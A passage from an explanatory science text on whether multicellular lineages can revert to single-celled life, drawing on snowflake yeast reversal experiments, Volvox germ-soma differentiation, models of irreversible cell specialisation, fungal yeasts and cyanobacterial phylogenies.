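The researchers then let the clusters evolve without selecting for settling. They used each of the five strains to start three replicate lines on plates and three in liquid, for a total of 15 lines in each environment. Every day they diluted each line 200-fold and gave it fresh food. After 4 days, single cells were in the majority in most of the plate lines from all five strains. After 17 days, single cells dominated most lines.

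Pieces of one to three cells had made up 10 to 30 per cent of the starting populations, and someone counting quickly could mistake these for revertants. But those pieces grew into clusters. Single cells isolated from the plates after 17 days produced only single-celled descendants, which showed that the yeast had evolved back to single-celled life.

In liquid, the clusters hardly changed for the first 14 days. They then gradually shrank, but after 30 days the populations still consisted mostly of clusters. In similar experiments by Ratcliff, which Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano cite as a personal communication, clusters still dominated after 160 days.

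A companion paper, *Adaptation, chance, and history in experimental evolution reversals to unicellularity*, confirms that strong selection against clusters produced single cells in every replicate line. Selection in favour of clusters slowed the reversals only slightly. The speed and course of the reversals still varied with each line's history and with chance.

### Why dispersal made the difference

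Clusters lost to single cells by twice as much on plates as in liquid, even though they had a measurable growth disadvantage only in liquid. There, single cells had a higher maximum growth rate (0.44 against 0.39 in the researchers' units) and reached half their maximum at about half the food concentration that clusters needed. On plates, the growth of the two types was statistically indistinguishable.

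In liquid, a cluster's interior limits its growth. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano treated each cluster as a sphere in which only an outer layer 7.5 micrometres thick can grow. This layer makes up about 39 per cent of the volume of a cluster with a radius of 50 micrometres, about 66 per cent at 25 micrometres, and all of it at 7.5 micrometres or less. The five strains' fitness in liquid followed the order this calculation predicts.

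A lineage in liquid can therefore avoid the disadvantage of large clusters by making smaller ones, without reverting to single cells. Once clusters are small enough for every cell to have access to food, single cells have no advantage over them.

On a plate, clustered cells are at a disadvantage because they land in fewer places. The researchers simulated this by scattering 25,000 single cells and 25,000 clustered cells over a grid of food patches. The clusters averaged 146 cells each, so they landed in only about 171 places. A cluster could beat single cells within its own patch because it started with more cells and took the food faster. But its cells soon exhausted the patch and competed with one another, while single cells had reached food all over the plate. Each daily transfer scattered the cells again and gave single cells the same advantage.

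When the researchers changed the simulation, the results fitted this explanation. Larger clusters did worse than smaller ones. Clusters were at less of a disadvantage when more cells were packed onto the plate, because single cells then also landed in crowded patches, and when colonies could spread faster into neighbouring patches. Very small clusters were at so little disadvantage that single cells would need about 240 generations, or 35 transfers, to replace them from an equal start. This probably explains why some small clusters survived on the plates for more than 30 days.

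The simulation left out the diffusion of food between patches, and in both the simulation and the experiment the researchers scattered the yeast themselves. On an undisturbed surface, a single cell would also stay close to its relatives. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano nonetheless suggest that poor dispersal helped keep early multicellular life off land. Many multicellular forms that did evolve on land assemble from separate cells and serve mainly to spread spores.

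The rarity of revertants cannot explain why clusters lasted in liquid, because the same five strains produced revertants on plates within days. The environment can explain it, because the clusters shrank, which removed most of the advantage a revertant would have had. If the clusters' 10 per cent disadvantage had stayed constant, revertants that started as one in a million cells should have outnumbered the clustered cells after about 26 days.

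A weak type 1 ratchet could have produced part of the same pattern. If life in clusters had made revertants 10 per cent less fit than the original ancestor, they would have had no advantage over clusters in liquid but still a large one on plates. The competitions tested clusters against that ancestor, not against revertants, so they do not rule out such a loss. Researchers could test for it by competing revertants from the plates with the original ancestor in both environments. After 60 days of settling selection, any harm that cell death or other cluster traits did to lone cells was too small to prevent reversion on plates.

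### Clumping strains that became single cells

Some wild and bakery yeasts form clumps without laboratory selection. In *Disadvantages and benefits of evolved unicellularity versus multicellularity in budding yeast*, Kuzdzal-Fick, Chen and Balázsi (2019) reversed the snowflake procedure on one such strain, descended from baking yeast. Each day they let the clumps sink for 45 minutes, then started the next culture from a small sample taken at the top of the tube. After 28 rounds, or roughly 190 generations, all three replicate lines had evolved single cells.

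Genome sequencing showed mutations in the gene *AMN1* in all three lines. One line contained two different *AMN1* mutations in separate groups of cells. In another, the *AMN1* mutation was the only change the researchers found in the single-celled isolate, so one mutation was probably enough to make the yeast single-celled again.

The connection to *ACE2* suggests why. Ducrocq, Laporte and Daignan-Fornier (2026) explain in *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* that in non-laboratory strains, the Amn1 protein causes the cell to break down the Ace2 protein. A mutation that disables *AMN1* would therefore leave the cell with enough Ace2 to separate from its daughters. Many different mutations can disable a gene, so this kind of reversion can evolve easily.

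The clumps recovered better than the single cells after rapid freezing and thawing and after exposure to ethanol or hydrogen peroxide, though they grew more slowly without stress. A population that regularly faced such stresses might keep its clumps even though mutation often produced single cells.

Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues selected cells that stayed near the surface, so their experiment shows that single-celled mutants were available but doesn't show that they would have taken over without that selection. The strain was also haploid, with one copy of each chromosome. In a cell with two copies, disabling only one copy of a gene usually changes nothing, so the number of mutations needed for reversion can depend on how many copies of the genome a cell has.

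In both sets of reversals, clusters lost to single cells because the clusters grew or spread less well. Neither set required selfish cells that exploited the rest of the group.

### What remained after reversion

The single-celled yeasts that evolved on plates differed from their first ancestor. *Historical effects during experimental evolution of multicellularity in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2025) describes what happened when researchers made some of them reproduce sexually by selfing. In selfing, a yeast cell with two copies of its genome makes spores with one copy each, which then mate with one another. This reshuffles the lineage's genetic variants without adding any from outside.

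Some of the single-celled yeasts produced clusters again after selfing, so these lineages had kept genetic variants that could make clusters. Either a working copy of the same gene or a mutation elsewhere in the genome must have masked the variants' effect until selfing separated them. When the researchers selected for fast settling again, the same yeasts rapidly evolved back into clusters.

In *Genotypic and Phenotypic Evolution in Experimental Microbial Populations*, Khey (2022) also started from secondarily single-celled yeasts and found that they generally regained clusters faster than the original ancestor had first evolved them. Replicates of the same lineage took similar amounts of time, but the time varied between lineages. A change in one gene had been enough to produce clusters the first time, but the second time the trait depended on several genes.

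In the 2025 experiments, some of the new clusters also had different arrangements of cells. A lineage's history over a few hundred generations had affected whether it could form clusters again, how quickly it did so and what the clusters looked like. The earliest adaptive changes had some of the most persistent effects.

This is a weaker form of historical dependence than entrenchment. Living in clusters left traces in the yeast's genome, but they did not stop it from returning to single-celled life. In some lineages they made it easier to change form again when conditions changed, which is the opposite of a ratchet's effect.

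One of Khey's single-celled isolates had become plastic, so its form depended on its surroundings. This ability came with a trade-off and hardly improved under further selection. In a separate experiment of 56 daily transfers, Conlin found that snowflake yeast could evolve plasticity in cluster size when the growth conditions, which included added salt and a higher temperature, predicted whether large or small clusters would do better. When the conditions gave no reliable cue, the yeast lost its plasticity. If changes are predictable, a lineage may therefore evolve to adjust its groups to each environment without needing to abandon them permanently.

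### Larger clusters and doubled genomes

Sixty days may be too short for a ratchet to build up. Ratcliff's laboratory has continued settling selection for much longer in the Multicellularity Long Term Evolution Experiment. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues, 2023) reports that clusters became up to 20,000 times larger over 600 rounds of daily selection. They also became much harder to break apart. Clusters of yeast that needs oxygen to grow increased far less in size, because oxygen has to diffuse into the cluster.

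The yeast's genome also changed. The cells began with two copies of each chromosome, but cells with four copies arose within the first 50 days. In ten replicate populations, these cells persisted for the next 950 days, or nearly 5,000 generations. This was unexpected, because their genomes are unstable and usually return to two copies in laboratory experiments.

The researchers found that the duplication lasted because the environment kept favouring large clusters, which explains its persistence without a ratchet. Cells with four copies are larger and longer, and they form larger clusters, which settle faster. When the researchers recreated the duplication, it gave this benefit immediately, and experiments with opposing selection suggested that the same benefit was why the duplication lasted. The four-copy cells would have persisted even if returning to two copies had remained easy.

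The same caution applies to size and toughness, because selection for fast settling favored both every day. Their persistence doesn't show what would happen if that selection stopped. Clusters 20,000 times larger might even be under stronger pressure to revert on a plate, since very few would land there.

The duplicated genome could still make reversion harder as a side effect, which would be type 2 ratcheting. If a cell could separate from its neighbours only by losing the function of a certain gene, a cell with four working copies would have to lose all four. But the extra copies would not be an obstacle if a mutation in just one copy could restore separation. Cells with four copies of the genome also tend to lose chromosomes, which could remove some of the working copies.

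Researchers could test for both types of ratcheting by growing frozen samples from different points in the long experiment in conditions that favor single cells. If clusters from day 1,000 took longer to revert than clusters from day 60, even after accounting for their size, that would be evidence of a ratchet. Measuring the revertants' fitness would then show whether they did worse alone or arose less often.

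### Groups that stay together and groups that come together

Pentz and colleagues compared two kinds of yeast group. They deleted *ACE2* in one set of yeast to make snowflake clusters. In a second set, they switched on *FLO1*, a gene that makes separate cells stick together in clumps called flocs. A snowflake cluster contains only close relatives, while a floc collects any sticky cells nearby. The researchers evolved 20 populations of each type for 24 weeks, alternating a day of growth with selection for fast settling. They then competed the evolved yeast against its ancestor.

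| Change after 24 weeks | Snowflake yeast | Floc yeast |
|---|---|---|
| Settling speed | 1.3 times the original | 12 times the original |
| Fitness gain during growth | 5.5 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Fitness gain during settling | 28 per cent | 3 per cent, not clearly different from zero |
| Fitness gain over three days of growth and settling | 7 per cent | 15 per cent |

The flocs settled much faster but gained little competitive advantage from it, because evolved cells stuck to ancestral cells and carried them to the bottom. On a scale where 0 means random mixing of the two types and 1 means complete separation, the flocs averaged about 0.06 and snowflake clusters scored 1. Only the lineage that built a snowflake cluster benefited from its success. Selection therefore favoured better groups in snowflake yeast and faster-growing cells in flocs.

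This supports part of the argument that a ratchet can start in clonal groups. Traits that benefit the group spread in snowflake yeast, and some of those traits might harm a lone cell. But the experiment did not measure how well the evolved cells would do alone, and nothing shows that the traits they gained would harm them.

Even a perfect ratchet might not yet have stopped the yeast from reverting to single cells. In the model by Libby and colleagues, a gain to groups harms lone cells by the same amount, and a revertant's advantage is c − 1.2S, where c is its advantage before the gain and S is the size of the gain. If the 7 per cent gain worked this way, the advantage would fall from 0.1 to about 0.016 in liquid, and from 0.2 to about 0.116 on plates. This is only a rough guide, because the values of c come from different strains grown on a different sugar. It suggests that 24 weeks could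 be enough to make reversion slow in liquid, but that revertants would still spread quickly on plates.

One of the paper's reviewers called reversing the selection "the key missing experiment". The reviewer had in mind conditions that favoured flocs over snowflakes, but also asked how quickly each type would lose its groups if selection for settling stopped. Pentz and colleagues replied that this was an interesting question but a different one from which strain was fitter. A test of entrenchment, however, has to answer it. The closest answer came from a single floc population that lost its ability to form flocs while selection for settling continued. The researchers suspected that cells that did not stick might have exploited those that did, but they had no evidence of such cheats. They had not seen any in 12 years of work on snowflake yeast either.

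### A report of entrenchment, and a cluster mutation that persists for another reason

There is one report of entrenchment in snowflake yeast, Conlin's *The entrenchment of multicellularity*, an undated conference summary of evolution experiments with digital organisms and yeast. In these experiments, mutations causing reversion changed in their effect on fitness (type 1 ratcheting) and became less available (type 2 ratcheting). Both changes could happen over a fairly short time.

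If the yeast experiments showed both effects clearly, they would be the most direct evidence of a ratchet in living cells. But the summary contains no measurements, and it omits how long the yeast evolved, which mutations caused reversion, and how much of the general finding came from yeast rather than digital organisms. The digital work has since appeared in full, but the yeast experiments apparently have not. For now, the reversals on plates are much better evidence of what snowflake yeast can do.

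Any such study also has to consider that a mutation that causes clustering may persist for reasons unrelated to living in clusters. Ducrocq and colleagues mixed equal numbers of snowflake and single-celled yeast that differed only in *ACE2*. They let the mixture grow until the food ran out, diluted it, and repeated this for more than 100 generations. Neither type increased relative to the other. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano, by contrast, measured a 10 per cent disadvantage for clusters in liquid, perhaps because their clusters had spent 60 days under selection for fast settling. The two studies also used different strains and growth media.

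When the researchers deleted *CLN3*, a gene that helps a resting cell start dividing again when food returns, snowflake yeast instead took over the mixture rapidly. This advantage appeared only when the yeast went through periods without food. When the researchers kept the yeast growing continuously for at least 70 generations, the two types stayed equal. Lengthening the resting periods from two days to five increased the snowflake yeast's advantage.

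This advantage came from another effect of losing *ACE2*, not from clustering. Ducrocq and colleagues made a strain that kept *ACE2* but lacked five of the enzymes that separate cells, and it formed similar clusters without gaining the advantage. They also broke up the *ACE2*-deficient clusters with sound waves, and the resulting single cells still restarted growth faster than ordinary cells without *CLN3*. Besides controlling cell separation, the Ace2 protein holds down the activity of a gene called *KSS1*. Without Ace2, *KSS1* becomes more active and raises the level of the protein Cln1, which partly makes up for the missing Cln3. Deleting *KSS1* removed the advantage.

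Clustering can thus spread as what Ducrocq and colleagues call a passenger phenotype, a side effect of selection on something else. The yeast here neither benefited from group life nor lost the ability to leave it, though someone who saw only the surviving clusters might conclude either. The form of *AMN1* found in many non-laboratory yeasts has the same two effects, so this could also happen outside the laboratory.

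A mutation of this kind can still make one way of reverting to single cells disadvantageous. If yeast without *CLN3* regained *ACE2*, its cells would separate but start growing more slowly after each period without food. Cells that restored the separating enzymes in some other way could separate and keep the faster start.

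## Volvox and animal cells that cannot live alone

The yeast cells that returned to single-celled life could still feed themselves, and any one of them could found a population. Most animal cells can do neither. Papoli Yazdi and colleagues sort multicellular organisms by how much of this independence their cells have lost. They also distinguish one-sided dependence between cells from mutual dependence.

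Cells in undifferentiated groups, such as the green algae *Tetrabaena* and *Gonium*, have lost the least independence. Their single-celled relative *Chlamydomonas* grows, divides several times inside its own wall, and releases daughters that swim away. In the colonial species, the last step of division is incomplete, so the daughters stay attached, but every cell can still reproduce. Under stress, *Gonium* colonies can fall apart into separate cells.

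Plants and the small pond animal *Hydra* have specialised cells whose roles can change. The growing tip of a plant shoot can make leaves or flowers. When researchers removed the stem cells that produce *Hydra*'s eggs and sperm, the animals still regenerated and reproduced from the remaining cells. But a single cell from a plant or a *Hydra* cannot rebuild the organism unless an experimenter intervenes, because it needs signals from the surrounding tissue.

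In most familiar animals and in the alga *Volvox carteri*, the split between germ and soma is permanent. Body cells need germ cells to pass on their genes, and germ cells need body cells to survive. These groups form a scale of increasing dependence, but Papoli Yazdi and colleagues do not assume that every lineage moved along it in the same way.

### Swimming cells and dividing cells in Volvox

*Volvox carteri* has only two types of cell. *Exploring germ-soma differentiation in Volvox* (Kirk and Kirk, 2004) describes an adult as a transparent sphere with thousands of small body cells at its surface and about 16 large reproductive cells, called gonidia, just beneath them. The body cells each have two flagella, which they beat to move the sphere, and they die after a few days. Nobody has found a way to make a normal body cell divide. The gonidia have no flagella, and only poison or a lack of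 energy stops them from dividing.

One reason for the split is mechanical. In these algae, the structures that anchor the flagella are also needed for cell division, and the rigid cell wall prevents them from doing both jobs at once. *A Hydrodynamics Approach to the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Solari, Kessler and Michod, 2006) reports that a flagellum can keep beating for up to five divisions after it loses its anchor. Five divisions produce 32 cells, but a *Volvox carteri* embryo goes through 11 or 12. The colony is denser than water, so it would sink if all its cells stopped swimming in order to reproduce.

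Weight is another problem, because a cell must become very large before it can divide into thousands of cells without growing between divisions. Solari and colleagues calculated that above a certain size, a colony of unspecialised cells would sink even if its cells could swim and divide at the same time.

The gonidia depend on the body cells to bring in nutrients as well as to keep them afloat. In *Multicellularity and the Functional Interdependence of Motility and Molecular Transport*, Solari, Ganguly and colleagues removed the flagella from *Volvox carteri* colonies and found that the colonies were more productive when the researchers made water flow past them. Beating flagella normally create this flow, which brings in nutrients.

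A young cell's size determines which type it becomes. The embryo divides evenly until it has 32 cells, and then 16 of them divide unequally. At the end of division, cells wider than about 8 micrometres become gonidia, which are the reproductive cells, and smaller ones become body cells. Researchers used heat to stop division at 128 cells, while most cells were still about 8 micrometres wide. Some of the adults had as many as 124 gonidia and very few body cells. Cells that would normally have produced only body cells could therefore still become reproductive.

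### What regA mutants regain

In simpler relatives of *Volvox*, every cell swims first and reproduces later. *Volvox carteri* has kept both stages but blocks one in each type of cell. The *lag* genes suppress swimming features in the large cells, and the *regA* gene suppresses reproduction in the small ones.

A single mutation that disables *regA* allows body cells, which otherwise never divide, to reproduce. The cells first develop normally and swim for a while, then grow, turn darker green and become working gonidia. Kirk and Kirk report that all 39 mutants of this kind in one analysis had mutations in the same gene.

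When a mutation lets *Volvox* body cells turn into reproductive cells, called gonidia, those cells still don't return to an independent life. Each divides to form a new multicellular sphere, whose own body cells later turn into gonidia too. Adding a mutation in one of the *gls* genes, which make the embryo's cells divide unequally, removes the difference between the two cell types from the start, so all the cells swim first and reproduce later. Solari and colleagues compare this double mutant to *Eudorina*, a simpler alga with no permanent body cells, but *Eudorina* is still a colony. The two mutations undo the division of labour but leave the group intact. To return to a single-celled form like *Chlamydomonas*, the daughter cells would also have to separate.

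Even the partial return seems to put the mutants at a disadvantage. Oxford University Press' *Volvox*, a textbook supplement, notes that nobody has found *regA* mutants in nature. Rare mutants are easy to miss, but these have at least two likely disadvantages. They lose swimming cells as the body cells turn into gonidia, and their cells are more easily damaged by heat. *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity* (Grochau-Wright, Nedelcu and Michod, 2023) reports that heat that leaves normal body cells unharmed causes *regA* mutant cells to kill themselves. This fits type 1 ratcheting, which would produce mutants that arise easily but do badly. However, these mutants are still colonies, so they are little evidence of how a lone cell would do.

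The history of *regA* helps explain why one mutation has such a large effect. *Chlamydomonas* has a related gene, *RLS1*, that reduces reproduction when nutrients run short. When deprived of phosphate, a mutant lacking *RLS1* at first outgrew normal cells but later survived less well. Grochau-Wright and colleagues propose that a gene of this kind took on a new role in the ancestors of *Volvox*, turning a temporary response to hardship into a permanent state in certain cells. Biologists have found *regA* in every species examined in the *Volvox* family, including those without body cells.

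How *regA* stops reproduction is less certain. The usual explanation is that it prevents cells from building chloroplasts, so they cannot grow large enough to divide. But photosynthesis genes are highly active in body cells, at about half the level in gonidia, so *regA* may act on other genes involved in growth. In either case, it switches reproduction off but leaves the necessary genes intact, because the gonidia use them in every generation.

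### When permanent body cells evolve

Permanent body cells die at the end of each generation, though they could have become offspring. *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation* (Gao, Park and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to find out when such cells evolve despite this loss. Each organism starts as one germ cell, and all its cells divide together for n rounds, which gives 2^n cells. At each division, daughter cells may switch from germ cell to body cell or back, with probabilities that the organism inherits. After the last round, every germ cell founds a new organism and every body cell dies.

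Body cells speed up growth, while switching roles slows it down. The length of each round is the product of two factors. One is 1 plus the average delay per cell from switching roles. The other falls from 1 to 1 − b as the share of body cells rises, where b is the largest fraction by which body cells can shorten a round. The strategy whose population grows fastest wins.

If cells can switch type without delay, permanent body cells never evolve. Suppose each daughter of a germ cell has a 10 per cent chance of permanently becoming a body cell. After three rounds of division, 27 per cent of the cells are body cells, which helps growth, but after ten rounds only 35 per cent are still germ cells (0.9^10). With a 2 per cent chance, 82 per cent are still germ cells after ten rounds, but only 6 per cent are body cells after three. An organism whose body cells can turn back into germ cells avoids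 this trade-off, because it can have many body cells while it grows and many germ cells when it reproduces. But its cells have to switch often, so it loses its advantage when each switch causes a long delay. The result was similar when each switch carried a risk of fatal cancer instead of a delay.

Permanent body cells build up slowly, so their evolution also requires that a small number of them already help the organism and that the organism be large enough for them to accumulate. When the penalty for switching was the same in both directions, permanent body cells evolved only in organisms of 64 cells or more. When the penalty for turning back was twice as large, they occasionally evolved at 32 cells.

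Living algae roughly fit the size limit. *Gonium*, with up to 16 cells, has no body cells, while about half the cells of the 128-celled *Pleodorina californica* are body cells that die with the colony. But the model's body cells can divide, unlike those of *Volvox carteri*. A reviewer of *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation* also objected that the model's body cells help throughout growth, while those of these algae do not. When Gao and colleagues let cells divide at different times, permanent body cells evolved much less often. Larger size may not always favour permanent body cells. In another model, from *Theoretical origins of extreme cell differentiation irreversibility*, organisms in which no cell type could change back evolved most reliably at intermediate sizes.

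The model by Gao and colleagues has no ratchet, because a mutation that lets body cells turn back into reproductive cells is always possible and would spread if switching reduced fitness only slightly. Permanent body cells persist because they remain advantageous. Every organism in the model grows to the same size, so there is no single-celled competitor, and the model cannot be used to test whether a lineage would return to single-celled life.

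### Why the shape of a group matters

Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues (2020), in *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor*, found that in groups where each cell touches only a few others, specialisation can be favoured even if doubling the effort put into a task at most doubles the result. Earlier theory held that cells should specialise only if the result more than doubles.

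In their model, each cell splits one unit of effort between survival (v) and reproduction (b). The returns are v^α and b^α, so they are proportional to effort when α = 1 and diminish when α is below 1. Cells can share the products of survival work, such as food, with their neighbours, but they cannot share reproduction, because each cell has to do its own dividing. The group's fitness is the sum, over all cells, of each cell's reproductive return multiplied by the survival benefits it has after sharing.

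Take four cells in a ring. If all of them divide their effort equally and α = 1, the group's fitness is 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. Now suppose that survival specialists alternate with reproductive specialists. Each survival specialist keeps a third of its product and gives a third to each neighbour. Each reproductive cell then receives two thirds, and the group's fitness is 2 × ⅔, or about 1.33. If every cell shared with every other, half of the survival product would go to cells that do not reproduce. The same equation then gives these results:

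| Returns on effort | Four generalists | Specialists in a ring | Specialists that all share with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (α = 1) | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Diminishing (α = 0.9) | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

A ring of cells can therefore favour specialists even when specialising makes them less efficient. With full sharing, larger rings favour some specialisation whenever α is above 0.75. Yanni and colleagues found similar effects in chains and in branching clusters like those of snowflake yeast. Early members of several lineages that later evolved complex bodies, including red algae, probably grew as chains. Specialists have this advantage only if cells share mainly with the cells they touch.

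In this model, a completely specialised cell has a fitness of zero on its own, because one type cannot reproduce and the other cannot survive. This dependence comes only from how the cells divide their effort. The model contains no genes that decay, so a lone cell that went back to splitting its effort equally between survival and reproduction would do as well as its solitary ancestor. Division of labour can therefore make cells completely dependent on one another before they lose anything a solitary cell needs.

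A lineage with sterile body cells also has to resist mutants that stop making them. In a mixed population of free cells, such a mutant could use what other lineages' body cells produce without making any of its own. *Multicellularity makes somatic differentiation evolutionarily stable* describes a test with yeast engineered to produce body cells, either as single cells or in clusters. The proposed explanation is that differentiation is stable in clusters because germ cells get preferential access to the benefits their own body cells provide.

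### Animal cells that die without their neighbours

Many animal cells also need continual chemical signals from neighbouring cells and the surrounding tissue to survive. When the signals stop, the cell activates a programme that kills it, even if it has enough food. The biologist Martin Raff wrote in a newspaper article, *Suicide*, that millions of healthy cells in a person's body kill themselves every minute. This process removes cells that are surplus or in the wrong place, including those that have left the body.

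Cells that need survival signals can sometimes still live freely. *Tetrahymena thermophila*, a single-celled pond organism, releases a substance that keeps it alive. In a very sparse culture the substance drifts away and the cells quickly die, but a dense enough population survives. An escaped animal cell could in principle do the same if it made its own survival signal, or it could lose the death programme through mutation.

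Cell division is under similar control. In *Chlamydomonas*, a set of proteins called the RB pathway measures a cell's size and determines how many times it divides. Papoli Yazdi and colleagues explain that in animals the same pathway also responds to signals from other cells, so that cells divide only when the body needs them to. An animal cell alone in a pond might therefore fail to divide even if nutrients were plentiful.

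An animal cell living alone would also lack the support of the rest of the body. Blood normally brings it dissolved food and oxygen, whereas the closest single-celled relatives of animals catch bacteria. Skin and immune cells protect it from microbes, and the kidneys keep the salt concentration of the fluid around it steady. In fresh water, most animal cells would swell and burst. Movement may be less of an obstacle, since some animal cells crawl and sperm swim.

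### How many mutations a return would need

Nobody knows how many mutations an animal cell would need to live alone, but some changes are much easier than others. A single mutation can remove a block, as in the *regA* mutants, but restoring the ability to catch food might require specific changes in several genes.

The mutations do not all have to occur in the same division, because a cell inherits the mutations its ancestors in the body acquired. Suppose, for illustration, that an animal has ten trillion cells, each with 50 divisions behind it, and that each necessary mutation occurs once in ten million divisions. About one cell in 200,000 would then have any particular mutation. If independence required one mutation, about 50 million of the animal's cells would have it. If it required two, about 250 cells would have both. If it required three, only one animal in 800 would contain even one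 cell with all of them, and if it required four, only one animal in 160 million would.

This calculation assumes that the mutations are independent and that none of them helps a cell multiply. A mutation that did would produce more cells in which the next one could occur, which is how many cancers develop. But a body cell's descendants normally die with the body, except in the few cancers that outlive their host, so all the changes a cell would need to live alone normally have to occur within one body's lifetime.

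Mutations in the germ line can build up over many generations, but every cell in the body inherits them. An animal whose cells all ignored death signals or divided without a signal to do so would probably die before it could pass on its mutations. Selection on whole animals can therefore remove the intermediate steps towards a free-living cell, even if that cell would do well. This makes a revertant less likely to arise, as in type 2 ratcheting.

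### Cells that cannot change back and lineages that can

Developmental irreversibility means that a cell cannot change back during its lifetime. It does not prove evolutionary irreversibility, which means that a lineage cannot return to an earlier state over generations. In *Volvox carteri*, body cells normally never divide, but a single inherited mutation produces body cells that do. Germ cells carry the whole genome, so a mutation in one of them can change how the bodies of all its descendants develop.

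Cell specialisation may also be less permanent than it once seemed. Nagai (2026) recounts that early developmental biologists, especially those who studied mammals, thought specialisation was one-way, and contrasts this view with growing evidence that cells can change roles. Changing roles does not make a cell independent, however. A *Hydra* cell that takes on a new role still needs the tissue around it.

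One strain of *Eudorina elegans* has no body cells but may descend from an ancestor that had them, although reconstructions of the family tree differ on this. The strain still has *regA*. If its ancestor did have body cells, the lineage lost a permanent division between germ and soma and continued to live in colonies.

A cell can have a whole genome and still lack the working genes it would need to live alone. Every animal that grows from an egg begins as a single cell, but the egg carries food from its mother and divides to build a body. Selection preserves the genes for building that body, but if the genes that only a free-living cell would use have decayed, the germ cells have no intact versions to pass on.

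## Single-celled descendants of multicellular organisms

Several multicellular lineages have become single-celled in nature. Some descend from chains of similar cells and now live freely in soil, lakes or the sea. Others descend from the cells of dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams, and can grow only inside another animal.

### Yeasts from filamentous fungi

Most fungi grow as filaments, threads of connected cells that spread through soil, wood or other food. Yeasts are fungi that spend all or most of their lives as single cells, and they evolved more than once. *Latent homology and convergent regulatory evolution underlies the repeated emergence of yeasts* (Nagy, Ohm and colleagues, 2014) compared 59 genomes and studied five groups in which yeast growth had independently become the main form. Brewer's yeast belongs to one of these groups, and *Cryptococcus neoformans*, which can infect people,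 belongs to another. There are at least five such groups, because some yeast-like fungi, such as the black yeasts, belong to none of those studied.

The ability to grow as a yeast is older than any of the five groups. Nagy and colleagues trace it to an ancestor that lived about 770 million years ago. Many of the genes for building and dissolving the wall between mother and daughter cells appeared around then. Another of these wall genes, *ENG1*, is older. Ace2, the protein that snowflake yeast can lose through a single mutation, controls *ENG1* in brewer's yeast.

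Filamentous fungi therefore had most of the tools for separating cells long before some of them became yeasts. Some species still switch between filaments and single cells as conditions change. Nagy and colleagues propose that a lineage became a yeast by changing when it used these tools, so that the single-celled form went from occasional to usual. In all five groups, one family of regulatory genes had multiplied, and some of its members control the switch between the two forms. This supports the proposal, but the same family also expanded in some fungi that do not grow as yeasts, such as *Aspergillus*, and the study did not alter the genes to test their role.

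Each of the five yeast groups gained between 100 and 636 genes and lost roughly 3,000 to 5,000. All five lost many genes for breaking down plant cell walls, and four lost every gene for hydrophobins, proteins that make the surface of a filament repel water. The groups kept the genes for copying DNA and for moving substances in and out of the cell. The exact number of losses is uncertain because Nagy and colleagues used Dollo parsimony, which allows a gene to arise only once but to disappear any number of times, so errors in matching genes between species can add losses that never happened. The counts changed when they built the gene trees in other ways, but the five groups still had exceptionally many losses.

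These losses could act as a ratchet in the opposite direction, making it harder for yeasts to return to multicellular life. A yeast that went back to growing as filaments would still lack the enzymes needed to rot wood. Some yeasts can still form filaments, but this does not restore all the abilities of their filamentous ancestors.

The return to single cells was probably easy because each part of a filament can absorb food through its own wall, and many fungi already spread as single-celled spores. But the ancestor may have been more complex than a simple filament. *Innovation and constraint leading to complex multicellularity in the Ascomycota* examines *Neolecta*, a fungus that has a complex body but lies outside the main group of such fungi. *Neolecta* and that group share 1,050 genes that are missing or very different in yeasts, which suggests that budding and fission yeasts descend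 separately from an ancestor with a rudimentary form of complex multicellularity.

Shared genes do not show what that ancestor looked like, and *Neolecta* seems to have evolved some features of its body independently. Even if the ancestor built fruiting bodies, as mushrooms and cup fungi do, a lineage could stop making them and still feed and grow, because they are temporary structures for spreading spores.

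### Inferring a loss from living species

Cyanobacteria are bacteria that photosynthesise and release oxygen, as plants do. Some live as single cells and others as filaments. The fossil record is too patchy to show one form turning into the other, so biologists infer these changes from family trees. They use DNA or protein sequences to work out how living species are related, record each one's form, and calculate the most likely forms of their ancestors.

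The simplest method, parsimony, is to choose the history with the fewest changes. Suppose species A and B are closest relatives, C is a more distant relative, and the lineage leading to all three began as single cells. A and C form filaments, while B is single-celled. Filaments could have evolved separately in A and C, or they could have evolved once, before the three species split, and then disappeared in B. Both histories need two changes, so parsimony cannot distinguish between them. *Genome fluctuations in cyanobacteria reflect evolutionary, developmental and adaptive traits* describes this problem in a data set with 12 filamentous species, where two gains of filaments fit the tree as well as one gain and one loss.

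Likelihood methods can break the tie by giving gains and losses separate rates. If losses happen twice as often as gains, a history with one gain and one loss is roughly twice as probable as one with two gains. The answer depends on the rates, which researchers have to estimate from the same tree or choose in advance.

### Cyanobacteria that gave up filaments

*The origin of multicellularity in cyanobacteria* applied these methods to 58 strains, half of them single-celled and half filamentous. It built the tree from one gene and repeated the analysis on 10,000 versions of the tree. It concluded that cyanobacteria began as single cells, evolved filaments early, and returned to single cells at least five times. One of these single-celled lineages, the ancestors of *Spirulina*, became filamentous again. A separate return to single cells produced *Prochlorococcus* and its marine relatives, tiny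 cells that are now abundant in the ocean.

Related strains tended to have the same form. The trees required about nine changes of form on average, compared with about 20 when the researchers shuffled the strains at random. For each of three early ancestors, the likelihood method gave a probability of 0.79 to 1.00 that it was multicellular. The probabilities stayed in that range even when the researchers set the rate of change in one direction to twelve times the rate in the other.

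Later trees built from more data give broadly the same result. Schirrmeister, Gugger and Donoghue (2015), in *Cyanobacteria and the Great Oxidation Event*, used 756 proteins from 65 strains and again found that most living cyanobacteria descend from an ancient multicellular lineage. *Origin of marine planktonic cyanobacteria* puts the first filaments at about 2.67–2.35 billion years ago and one switch back to single cells at about 1.99–1.42 billion years ago.

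The number of losses also depends on where the tree begins. Most researchers place the first split between *Gloeobacter*, a single-celled genus, and all other cyanobacteria. In some trees, the first split is instead between the group containing *Prochlorococcus* and all the rest. *Prochlorococcus* might then come from a line that was always single-celled, which would eliminate one of the supposed losses.

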